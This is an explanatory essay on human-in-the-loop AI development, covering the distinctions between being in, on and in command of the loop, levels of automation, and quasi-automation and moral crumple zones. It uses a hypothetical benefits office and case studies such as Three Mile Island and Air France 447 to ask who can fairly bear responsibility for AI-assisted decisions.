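# Human-in-the-loop AI development and the trade-off between human agency and responsibility

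## What it means to keep a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" describes arrangements in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot learn something or act until a person gives input or approval. A doctor who must confirm a diagnosis that software suggests is in the loop, as is a worker who labels the photographs from which an image classifier learns. Human-in-the-loop frameworks apply the idea to a system's whole life, from the choice of its purpose to its daily use and revision. Their advocates claim that AI can extend what people can do while people stay answerable for the result. Critics reply that many such arrangements leave a person with the blame but very little control.

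### Three origins of the phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages, and the person has a different job in each.

In aviation, the person in the loop is an operator who watches automated equipment and prevents harm when it goes wrong. This is hard because, as Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, operators lose skill and awareness as automation takes over their work, so they are least ready when they have to step in.

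In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person in the loop authorises force. How that role is worded can determine which systems an army may deploy. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of practitioners, worked on defence surveillance under a national law that makes humans responsible for lethal decisions. That law rules out systems that act on their own under human supervision, however capable they are.

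In machine learning, the person supplies labels and corrections. A common method is active learning, in which the system repeatedly selects the examples with the most uncertain predictions for an annotator to label. The annotator doesn't authorise anything and may never see the finished system in use. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that computer scientists use the same phrase for this annotator and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

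Mitchell and her co-authors argue that the three jobs now all fall to the ordinary user of an AI agent, software that carries out a task over many steps with little instruction. When a coding agent asks for permission to run a command, the user has to spot possible harm and authorise the action, and the answer may later become training data. The user can therefore do all three jobs by clicking "approve", but does them poorly when tired.

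### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Baum and Laux replace the picture of a loop with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is in the loop, a position they compare to a gate. If the system carries on, and the person could only have stopped or changed what it did, the person is on the loop, which they compare to a switch.

Requiring a person's approval and giving a person a veto can look almost identical on a screen. At level 5 of the well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. On that scale, the change is one more increment of machine authority. Baum and Laux treat it as a change of kind, and for practical purposes they seem right, because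 the two arrangements fail differently. If an approver falls ill, work piles up and somebody notices, whereas outputs still go out if the person holding the veto is ill.

A person can be on the loop without watching the system live. Baum and Laux also count someone who reviews the system periodically to correct its future behavior, or who sets limits in advance and can revise them later. Their example of a self-driving car shows that a person's role depends on the decision. If the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route unless the driver objects, the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so a person can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

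"In command" means having authority over the whole system. A footnote in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the capability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides one output, while a governance committee acts on the whole system by restricting the AI to certain groups of patients.

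These terms are not used consistently. The same footnote extends "on the loop" to cover intervention while designers are still at work, whereas Baum and Laux confine both terms to a system in operation. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. If the trial cannot act on a prediction without that approval, the approval is a gate, and the researcher is in the loop in the ordinary sense. It seems most useful to keep the causal test and apply it to learning as well as acting, since an annotator can be as necessary to what a system learns as an approver is to what it does.

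A person can also be in the loop without overseeing the system. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people whom an organisation has prepared to monitor a system and placed where they can intervene to reduce its risks. Someone who approves every output without judging it doesn't oversee the system, even if the process requires their approval. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and set up oversight accordingly.

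Most practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described a person in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to people on the loop. An interviewee from the energy industry wanted to start with human approval and gradually remove the human as confidence grew. These expectations come from one set of interviews and don't explain how anyone would know whether the confidence was justified.

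### A benefits office

In a hypothetical public benefits office, an AI system proposes decisions on 1,000 claims a day. Thirty of these proposals (3%) are wrong. Some would refuse people who qualify, and others would pay people who don't. The office has four reviewers who check the proposals, each working six hours a day. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The reviewers have a combined 24 hours of reviewing time a day. If the office requires human approval for every claim, they have about 86 seconds for each. Each reviewer then sees 250 proposals a day, of which seven or eight are wrong, so long runs of sound proposals separate the wrong ones.

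The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. If all 30 wrong proposals reach the reviewers and they stop 18, the catch rate is 60%, and 12 wrong decisions go out to claimants. The rate excludes errors in claims that no reviewer sees, so it can be high even when many errors go uncaught. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong or to miss what the machine fails to flag, can lower the rate.

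The office could instead let routine claims through and rely on escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. In a similar example from the EDPS, a welfare system should recognise a claim that doesn't fit its criteria, such as one where income records conflict with the declared income, then alert an operator and hand the claim over if necessary. The EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen, because a system may register high uncertainty and go ahead anyway unless its designers have built in an explicit way to defer.

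### The lifecycle, with a decision at each stage

By the time a claim reaches a reviewer, other people have already made most of the choices that determine what the reviewer sees. They make these choices across the stages of the AI system's lifecycle, which are setting its purpose, collecting data, training, testing, release, use, monitoring and revision. Two organisations usually share these stages, a developer that builds the system and a deployer that puts it to use under its own authority. In the example, the developer is a software company and the deployer is the benefits office.

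| Stage | A typical human decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | May the system propose refusals, or only approvals? | The office's management |
| Collecting data | Which past claims count as correctly decided? | The developer, with experienced caseworkers |
| Training | How much worse is a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment? | The developer, on the office's instructions |
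| Testing | What error rate, and for which claimants, rules out release? | The office's management |
| Release | Does the system start with one type of benefit or all of them? | The head of the office |
| Use | Does this proposal stand, change or fail? | A reviewer |
| Monitoring | Does a rise in successful appeals justify a halt? | A supervisor |
| Revision | Should the system get new training, new rules or no further use? | The developer and the office together |

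People involved early in development can change a system's basic design. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on diaries that two engineers kept while building a customer-support chatbot. The first prototype retrieved its answers from the company's manuals, and these often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The team then redesigned the system around procedures that people had written, a change that no reviewer approving individual answers could have made. It also gave support staff a web interface where they could update topics and log questions that the chatbot had failed to resolve. This is one company's project, recounted by its builders, so it can't show how often such interventions help.

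The project also fits the broader view in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which extends human involvement from requirements and design to operations and governance. On this view, people can shape a system at many points, and a reviewer's approval is often one of the later ones.

### Agency and control

Human agency is a person's ability to form their own aims and judgments and to bring about outcomes that follow from them. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe it as the capacity to make informed decisions. In their example, an AI screens retinal images for eye disease caused by diabetes. The physician reviews its findings in light of the patient's reports and a physical examination, using the software's help to reach their own judgment.

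It can be difficult to tell whether the judgment really is the person's own. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have reached it by independent means. A judge who weighs a risk score against the facts of a case could have, but a surgeon who sees the boundaries of tissue through an AI-generated overlay could not, because the overlay supplies part of what the surgeon is judging. Neither arrangement is bad in itself, but a system is harder to check when it provides the person's only view of the case. A benefits reviewer who reads the proposal before the file may move from the judge's position towards the surgeon's.

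A system can also affect different people's agency in different ways. One that lets the office settle claims faster may help managers achieve their aims but leave reviewers with less room for judgment. The effect on claimants depends on whether they get the right decision and can contest a wrong one.

Control, which is narrower than agency, is the power to change what a system does, in time and with enough understanding to use that power well. People can have a formal role in the process and still lack the power, the time or the understanding. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and according to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were at the controls, but they had limited information and training about an automated system that sometimes pushed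 the nose down, and they struggled to override it in an emergency. Two fatal crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, including from its internal states, is meant to provide some of the understanding that control requires.

Operators with the authority to override a system may still not do so. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct.

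### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Writers on AI have adapted his list, and the four kinds used in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) matter most here.

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that a person's actions caused. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a reviewer's duty to check. Moral responsibility makes someone an appropriate target of praise or blame, and philosophers commonly hold that it requires both control and knowledge. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* argues that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.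 Those duties have to rest with people or institutions.

Suppose the system in the benefits office proposes to refuse a claim because it has misread an income record. The reviewer has 86 seconds to decide, and her screen shows the proposal but not the income record. She approves the refusal, and a family that qualifies for support misses a rent payment.

The reviewer's approval helped cause the refusal, since it could not have gone out without her. She also had a duty to check the claim. But she had neither the time nor the information to find the mistake, so it seems wrong to blame her much. A manager who set the pace of her work, knowing it would weaken the checks, is more to blame, even though the manager never saw the claim. The office itself might be liable, depending on the law.

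If the refusal instead goes out automatically unless a reviewer stops it, and no reviewer opens the file, the reviewer's causal role shrinks to an omission at most. Her written duties may be unchanged, and the family is no better off. An office can therefore change who causes an error just by changing what happens when staff do nothing.

Papers differ on how closely the four kinds of responsibility are connected. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causing an outcome as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. But *What's my role?* (2024) allows for vicarious responsibility, where someone answers for an outcome without having contributed to it. The second position seems to describe the law more accurately, since employers can be liable for what their employees do.

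Drawing on work in medicine, Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that adding people to a process can create a "moral crumple zone", in which those people take the blame for failures that began in an opaque system. The benefits office has a strong incentive to describe its four reviewers as a safeguard, but with 86 seconds per claim, they may mostly serve to take the blame. With more time, better information or fewer claims, the same four people might direct far more work than they could do by hand, and fairly be held responsible for it. The question is whether people can gain agency as AI does more of the work and still rightly bear responsibility for the outcome.

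## Whether people can gain agency without shedding responsibility

People can do more with AI and still answer for the results only if four conditions hold. AI has to do more of the work without reducing people's control. That control has to help people pursue their own aims. The people who exercise it have to understand enough for praise or blame to be fair. Organisations have to give this control to the same people they hold responsible. Some systems may not meet all four conditions, so it makes most sense to ask when they hold.

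### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. In the version Sheridan later published with Parasuraman and Wickens, the computer gives no help at level 1. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. From level 7 it acts without asking. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores people altogether.

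Each step up this scale takes some control away from people. If automation always works like that, the benefits office can't hand more of its work to AI without reducing its staff's control over claims. It would have to choose between speed and having people who could fairly be held responsible for the decisions.

Sheridan's scale is a poor guide to control. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports. Suppose two offices both let software settle claims without asking. In one, staff get a full account of every decision and a week to reverse it, while in the other they get neither. The software does the same share of the work in both, yet only the first office has much control over it. Sheridan seems to have had doubts about how people used the scale. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his remark that people had taken the published levels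 more seriously than expected.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, puts automation on one axis and human control on the other. He illustrates the four resulting combinations with devices that give pain relief to hospital patients.

| Automation | Human control | Everyday example | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
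| High | Low | An airbag | Sensors and software choose every dose |
| Low | High | Playing the piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose |
| High | High | A phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose |

The fully automatic device can adjust doses to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. The simple trigger solves that problem but creates a risk of overdose, so it needs a lock. The lock typically blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient still asks for relief, while software uses data about the patient and the disease to choose the dose. The device also explains why it limits the medication. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these devices,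 deal with failures and use the records to improve the next version.

The design works because the patient decides when the pain needs treatment and the software decides how much medicine is safe. There is still a trade-off over the size of a single dose, since more control for the software means less for the patient. Automation and human control can both increase across a whole system, but a promise of "high human control" means little until we know which decisions it covers and who makes them. Responsibility is divided similarly. If the software miscalculates the dose, the hospital and the manufacturer are accountable, not the patient who squeezed the trigger.

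Shneiderman doesn't think every device should combine high automation with high human control. Airbags have to deploy too fast for anyone to intervene, and people who play the piano usually want to play it themselves. He also warns that too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes. To prevent one such mistake, a jet's thrust reversers engage only after a sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

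He argues from examples rather than experiments, and acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. The examples do show that more automation doesn't always mean less control. However, in many of them, such as thermostats, lifts and cameras, users can immediately see whether they got what they wanted. A benefits reviewer can't, because a wrongful refusal can look exactly like a correct one.

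### Human involvement as a design objective

Under a proposal from August 2026, AI developers would optimise for active human involvement as well as performance and safety. This would affect both how they train models and how the models interact with users. People could take part as collaborators, who work with the AI while it produces something, or as verifiers, who check the output thoroughly.

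Collaboration seems most useful when a task has no single right answer. A historian could ask an AI to summarise the facts, then choose which ones matter, consider the narratives it suggests, argue with it about her own, and write the account herself. Translating a script from one programming language into another leaves much less to decide, so an AI could do it alone. On this view, people have a reason to take part if they have their own beliefs about what the result should be, even if they are no better at the task than the AI.

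The proposal also favours questions that require a written answer. Current models often offer a few options and recommend one, which the user is likely to accept even if it isn't the best. A report based on the user's logs could then show how much they contributed, perhaps by counting their new ideas or the times they contradicted the AI.

Such a measure would be easy to game, as the proposal acknowledges. A user could score well by contradicting the AI at random. People can also become more involved without gaining agency. If benefits reviewers had to type a reason for every approval, they would be more involved, but they would have less time to read the file and no more power to change the process. So far the proposal is an outline and does not test whether the resulting systems would help people achieve their aims.

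Its case for verifiers includes the strong premise that, in fields such as medicine and law, nobody can take responsibility for an AI's output until they completely understand it.

### How much a responsible person has to understand

Responsibility can't require complete understanding, or people would be responsible for very little of what they do with tools or through other people. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A hospital director answers for surgeons whose operations she couldn't perform. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar convention for ordinary machines, the "instrumental theory", under which we usually hold the operator responsible if a machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer if it doesn't. For example, drivers who hit a cyclist are not excused because they don't understand how the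 engine works.

Part of the problem is that the premise can refer to complete understanding of the output or of the process behind it. A lawyer who signs a brief should fully understand its arguments and check that the cases it cites exist. She doesn't need to know how a language model drafted it, just as she wouldn't need a theory of how a junior colleague thinks.

With other outputs, even complete understanding isn't much help. A proposal to refuse a claim may be a single word, which the reviewer understands perfectly without knowing whether it's right. To find out, she has to check the income record or know when the software tends to go wrong. Doctors had this second kind of knowledge about aspirin, because they had learned from long experience what it did and when it was dangerous.

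Comparing AI to a subordinate or an instrument also has its limits. A manager can ask employees for their reasons, and careless employees take some of the blame, which software can't do. Kropp and Renner, writing about automation in healthcare, quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman on the familiar management dilemma that agents become less reliable as they become more able to pursue their own interests rather than ours. The instrumental theory depends on a specification that separates normal operation from malfunction, but AI systems that learn from data often have no such clear line. In the benefits office, for example, the software makes 30 wrong proposals a day while working as usual.

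A weaker premise seems right, that people can answer for an AI's output only if they know enough to judge when it's reasonable to rely on it and have some way to find out when it isn't. The knowledge they need depends on the stakes and on how easy the errors are to spot.

### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) propose a way for people to keep this kind of knowledge while they work. Instead of delegating research to autonomous agents, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would use tools that extend their own agency. The tools would rely on "base" language models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues. Kees and Janus argue that such models have no stable goals of their own, so people can supply the direction.

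Kees and Janus's main example is Loom, an interface that generates many continuations of a text and arranges them as a tree. A researcher can drop the branches that go wrong, return to an earlier point or generate more text from a promising one. With practice, she also develops a sense of how the model behaves. Kees and Janus call this combination of researcher and model a "cyborg" if human preferences alone steer the thinking. They contrast it with a "genie", which takes an instruction and then pursues the goal without further guidance.

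It may be hard to keep tools from turning into genies. Kees and Janus compare the problem to building a more accurate missile. Engineers can improve its shape and aim, but unpredictable winds still limit its accuracy. They can get past that limit by adding a computer that steers towards the target, which gives the missile some of the goal-directed work. Developers are tempted to improve AI tools in the same way. They could even record how researchers steer a model and use the data to automate the steering.

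It's also difficult to establish that only the human steers, because the researcher chooses among branches that the model generated. Kees and Janus admit that much of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. They were writing in 2023, when language models struggled to stay on track through long tasks. Agents have since become far more capable, so a method that waits for a person to read and choose now has to compete with faster ones.

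Still, someone who works this way can reasonably be called responsible for the result, because she has read the text as it developed and chosen its direction many times. This takes skill and a lot of attention to one piece of work, and the benefits office can't give that much attention to each of 1,000 claims a day.

### Quasi-automation

Many organisations instead add a person to the end of an automated process, which is much cheaper. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this "quasi-automation" when the person does little more than rubber-stamp the result.

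The driver of a self-driving car may not have time to take over in an emergency. Studies that Wagner cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control after the automation hands over, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. The driver's presence reassures the public and ensures that there is someone to hold liable, but it may do little to prevent an accident.

Wagner also discusses border police, who use algorithms to select air passengers for searches. Officers can in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks they rarely would, partly because the police also use the searches to test whether the algorithm picks out the right people. An officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, but Wagner found no framework that would make the software's developers liable. His account of how officers behave draws partly on conversations with people who know the field,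 so it's weaker evidence than the measurements of drivers.

Facebook's content moderators had only a few seconds for each item, and algorithms determined which complaints reached them. Wagner suggests that the company employed them partly to do work it couldn't yet automate and partly to give the impression of human agency.

Organisations may have a legal reason to create this impression. Some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, apply only to fully automated decisions, so a company might try to avoid them by adding a person. European data protection authorities responded that a token gesture doesn't count as human intervention. Wagner made a similar point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca, when he described processes in which someone looks at an automated decision for three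 to five seconds.

He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. It's more likely when people have little time, poor qualifications, heavy liability, little support or incomplete information, when they have to adapt to the system, or when they lack the authority to change its decisions. The benefits office does badly on time and information, since reviewers have 86 seconds per claim and can't see the income record. Wagner et al. (2025) also ask what options people get. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a proposal can't correct one that is partly right.

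Two of the seven criteria, rare disagreement and heavy liability, need careful interpretation. Wagner says that people with real authority should use it regularly, and he treats very rare disagreement as a warning sign. But how much disagreement to expect depends on how often the system is wrong. Each reviewer in the benefits office sees seven or eight wrong proposals among 250, so one who overturns eight a day may be doing excellent work, while one who overturns 40 is probably making new mistakes. If the software made one error in 10,000 claims, even a perfect reviewer would almost always agree with it. Heavy liability isn't a reliable sign of rubber-stamping either, since surgeons carry a great deal of it and still make their own decisions. It becomes suspicious when it comes with very little agency.

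Wagner proposes matching responsibility to agency. People with more agency would accept more liability, and organisations couldn't expect those with little agency to carry much. Companies would also lose the legal benefits of having a human in the loop if that person had no meaningful decision to make, which would give companies a reason to provide more time and training.

### The moral crumple zone

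Operators often take the blame regardless of how much control they had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining backup pumps. News reports blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Managers had known for weeks about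 trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the flight computers handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had made a basic mistake, but the two junior pilots had gained most of their experience in Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring systems than flying by hand. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem.

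Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and she doesn't oppose it. She objects that control has spread to designers, managers and machines, while responsibility has not. American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. This can be a useful way to assign role responsibility, since somebody has to have the final say, but it is much harder to defend as a measure of how much the pilot is to blame.

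Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that they had received no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident. That seems plausible, because the nearest operator is easy to identify before anyone knows the cause. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments on how people assign blame can test it more directly.

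These cases undermine the argument that automation is safe because a named person will still be responsible. An organisation can keep somebody formally responsible long after that person has lost any real control. The cases don't show that people must lose control as automation increases.

### When oversight helps a bad system into use

A human check can also do harm before anything goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. According to the evidence he reviews, people can't perform the checks that the policies require. He argues that the policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look legitimate, because everyone assumes the checks will work. This gives governments a false sense of security and lets both them and their suppliers avoid accountability. In the *Financial Times* in 2025, Green attributed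 the failure of these checks partly to overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, as the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) reports.

If Green is right, a reviewer who catches some errors may still leave the public worse off. Suppose the benefits office would never let its software run unsupervised but agrees to use it because four reviewers will check the proposals. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 12 wrong decisions still go out each day. If caseworkers got five claims in 1,000 wrong before the software, adopting it because of the promised review has more than doubled the number of errors. If they got 40 wrong, claimants are much better off with the software, even though the review is poor.

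Whether oversight legitimises bad systems depends on what an agency would have done without it and how well the old process worked. A survey of policies can show what governments assume about reviewers, but it can't settle either question.

Green instead proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would put responsibility on people who can reject a system, rather than on reviewers who can only deal with its outputs.

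### The responsibility gap

Wagner, Elish and Green worry that responsibility falls on the wrong people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody who can justly be held responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his account of a "responsibility gap", where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, and if neither controls what it does, it would be unjust to blame either. Robert Sparrow later extended this argument to lethal autonomous weapons.

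*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes two views of the responsibility gap: fatalists think that nobody can close it, while deflationists think that existing institutions can cope. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, of which blame is only one. People can also take responsibility by explaining what happened and making corrections for the future.

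*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also rejects the gap, calling it a "mirage", but for a different reason. It argues that systems built around optimisation can't respond to norms as a responsible agent must, so they can't take any share of responsibility. Designers remain responsible for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting and pressures in which it works, and operators for checking it.

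This argument doesn't show that a person must be responsible when a machine can't be. A storm can't bear responsibility either, but that doesn't mean a person is to blame for the damage. Even if the machine bears no responsibility, we still have to ask whether anyone had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. The division of duties is a useful plan for who should do what, but it closes the responsibility gap only if people can carry out their duties.

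A better reply to Matthias is that a system's error rate can be quite predictable even when its individual errors are not. The benefits office can't tell which claims its software will get wrong tomorrow, but it knows there will be about 30. Managers who use the software anyway have chosen to accept that error rate. It is fair to hold them responsible for this choice and for how quickly the office finds and helps the affected families.

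If no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed a failure, the office may still have to compensate people and correct the system, as Tigard's view suggests, but there may be nobody to blame. John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. This desire to punish may help explain why operators are so often blamed.

### Meaningful human control

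In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions under which human control would prevent a responsibility gap. They called this "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons favoured a different action, the system would act differently. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

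Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual outputs. An airbag can satisfy both if it inflates when people would want it to and its engineers understand its effects and accept responsibility for them. Shneiderman, however, lists airbags under low human control because the driver can't do anything about them in the moment. Both descriptions can be true, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are concerned with whether a system's behaviour fits people's reasons, while Shneiderman is concerned with what users can do. A person may need both kinds of control when the system's designers haven't anticipated every situation.

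The benefits office might fail both conditions. It wants to refuse only people who don't qualify, but if the software regularly misreads one type of income record, its refusals in those cases don't track whether the applicant qualifies. Tracing might also fail, because the developer, the manager and the reviewer together know enough to prevent the mistake, but none of them does alone. The developer knows that the software misreads these records but not that reviewers can't see them. The manager knows how little time the reviewers have but has never heard about the misreadings. The reviewer knows only what is on her screen.

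The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons should count. Managers may want to save money, while claimants want a fair hearing and legislators want the office to apply the rules consistently. A system could follow the managers' reasons perfectly and still treat claimants badly. Efforts to maintain control over a machine may also undermine the benefits of automating the work, as *The Start Button Problem* warns.

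### Knowledge, time, power and skill

Whether a person can gain agency and fairly remain responsible seems to depend on four things. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked knowledge of the water level. Drivers of self-driving cars may have too little time to take over. Border officers have little practical power to refuse a search that an algorithm suggests, and the junior pilots of Flight 447 had little practice at flying by hand. Each condition raises questions about how an organisation builds and uses an AI system:

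- What does a person need to see in order to tell a good output from a bad one, and do explanations from the system help?
- If nobody has time to examine every case properly, which ones should reach a person?
- Which decisions do people keep for themselves during development, and can they still correct or stop the system once it's in use?
- Can reviewers catch errors after months of mostly agreeing with the system, and how would their organisation know if they couldn't?

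It also matters how knowledge, power and time are spread across an organisation. The benefits office may have a developer who could recognise an error, a manager who could halt the system and a reviewer who would have spotted the mistake with another five minutes. If each can truthfully say that they lacked something they needed, it is unclear who should answer to the family that missed its rent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

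## Deciding which development decisions people keep

An organisation can start by listing the decisions it will face at each stage of a system's lifecycle, then naming who makes each one, what evidence they need, who can veto it and who answers for it. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues for settling these matters before deployment. A reviewer adds little unless somebody has the power to suspend the system and accepts responsibility when it fails.

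### Decision rights in the benefits office

The benefits office might divide its decisions as follows. Answering for a decision here means having to explain it and correct mistakes, though someone else may be legally liable.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence needed | Who can veto | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose:** may the system propose refusals? | Head of the office | Caseworkers' current error rate; likely harm to claimants | Legal adviser | Head of the office |
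| **Data:** which past claims count as correctly decided? | Senior caseworker | A fresh check of a sample, including successful appeals | Appeals manager | Senior caseworker |
| **Training:** how much worse is a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment? | Head of the office | What each mistake costs a family and the public | Legal adviser | Head of the office for the figure, developer for applying it |
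| **Testing:** which error rates rule out release? | Operations manager, before seeing any results | Caseworkers' error rates for each group of claimants and type of record | Appeals manager | Operations manager |
| **Release:** one benefit or all of them? | Head of the office | Test results; a trial of the reviewers' catch rate | Appeals manager | Head of the office |
| **Use:** does this proposal stand? | Reviewer | The whole file, including the income record | Supervisor | Reviewer for the check, operations manager for the time and information |
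| **Monitoring:** should the system halt? | Supervisor | Successful appeals; regular checks of settled claims | Nobody | Supervisor |
| **Revision:** new training, new rules or no further use? | Head of the office | The developer's diagnosis; a new test | Appeals manager | Head of the office for the choice, developer for the repair |

The head of the office should make the training decision because it is a value judgment, even though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the software estimates each claimant's chance of qualifying. If wrongly refusing a claimant is as bad as wrongly paying one, the software should propose a refusal whenever that chance is below 50%. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad, the software should propose one only when the chance is below about 17%. A claimant with a 30% chance would be refused under the first setting and paid under the second, and an engineer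 has no special authority to choose between them.

The list of evidence is meant to stop knowledge from staying in one part of the organisation. The family in the earlier example missed its rent because the developer, the manager and the reviewer each knew only part of the problem. Under this arrangement, the head of the office can't approve a release without learning the error rates for each type of record and whether reviewers catch the errors.

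Several vetoes go to the appeals manager, who sees the harm from wrong decisions and, ideally, doesn't have to meet targets for speed. Nobody can veto a halt. A needless halt delays payments, which matters to families, but the office can usually clear a backlog more easily than it can find and repair weeks of wrongful refusals. The head of the office should have to approve any restart.

These measures don't give reviewers more than 86 seconds per claim, but they make the operations manager answerable for that time limit, which is better than leaving the reviewer to answer for everything.

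### The NIST framework

In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. "Govern" covers the policies and lines of authority for the other three. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them.

Suksakul and colleagues say that governance applies across the other three functions and that the work continues throughout the system's life. NIST also asks organisations to consult people who know the field and to let those affected report problems or appeal against outcomes. It doesn't present its list of actions as a checklist or fixed sequence.

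The framework can help the benefits office find gaps in its plan. In the table above, for instance, only staff and their suppliers make decisions. Claimants provide evidence only through their appeals, so a claimant who doesn't know how to appeal has no influence. To follow NIST's advice on appeals, the office would have to make sure claimants know how to appeal before relying on successful appeals as a warning sign.

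But the framework doesn't specify whether a supervisor may halt the system alone, or how many successful appeals should trigger a halt. Suksakul and colleagues object that it lacks concrete mechanisms for assigning roles, setting checkpoints and escalating cases. They describe it fairly, but this may not be much of a criticism, since guidance written for banks, hospitals and benefits offices can't name the right person in each. Still, an organisation could work through all four functions and have nobody who can stop the system.

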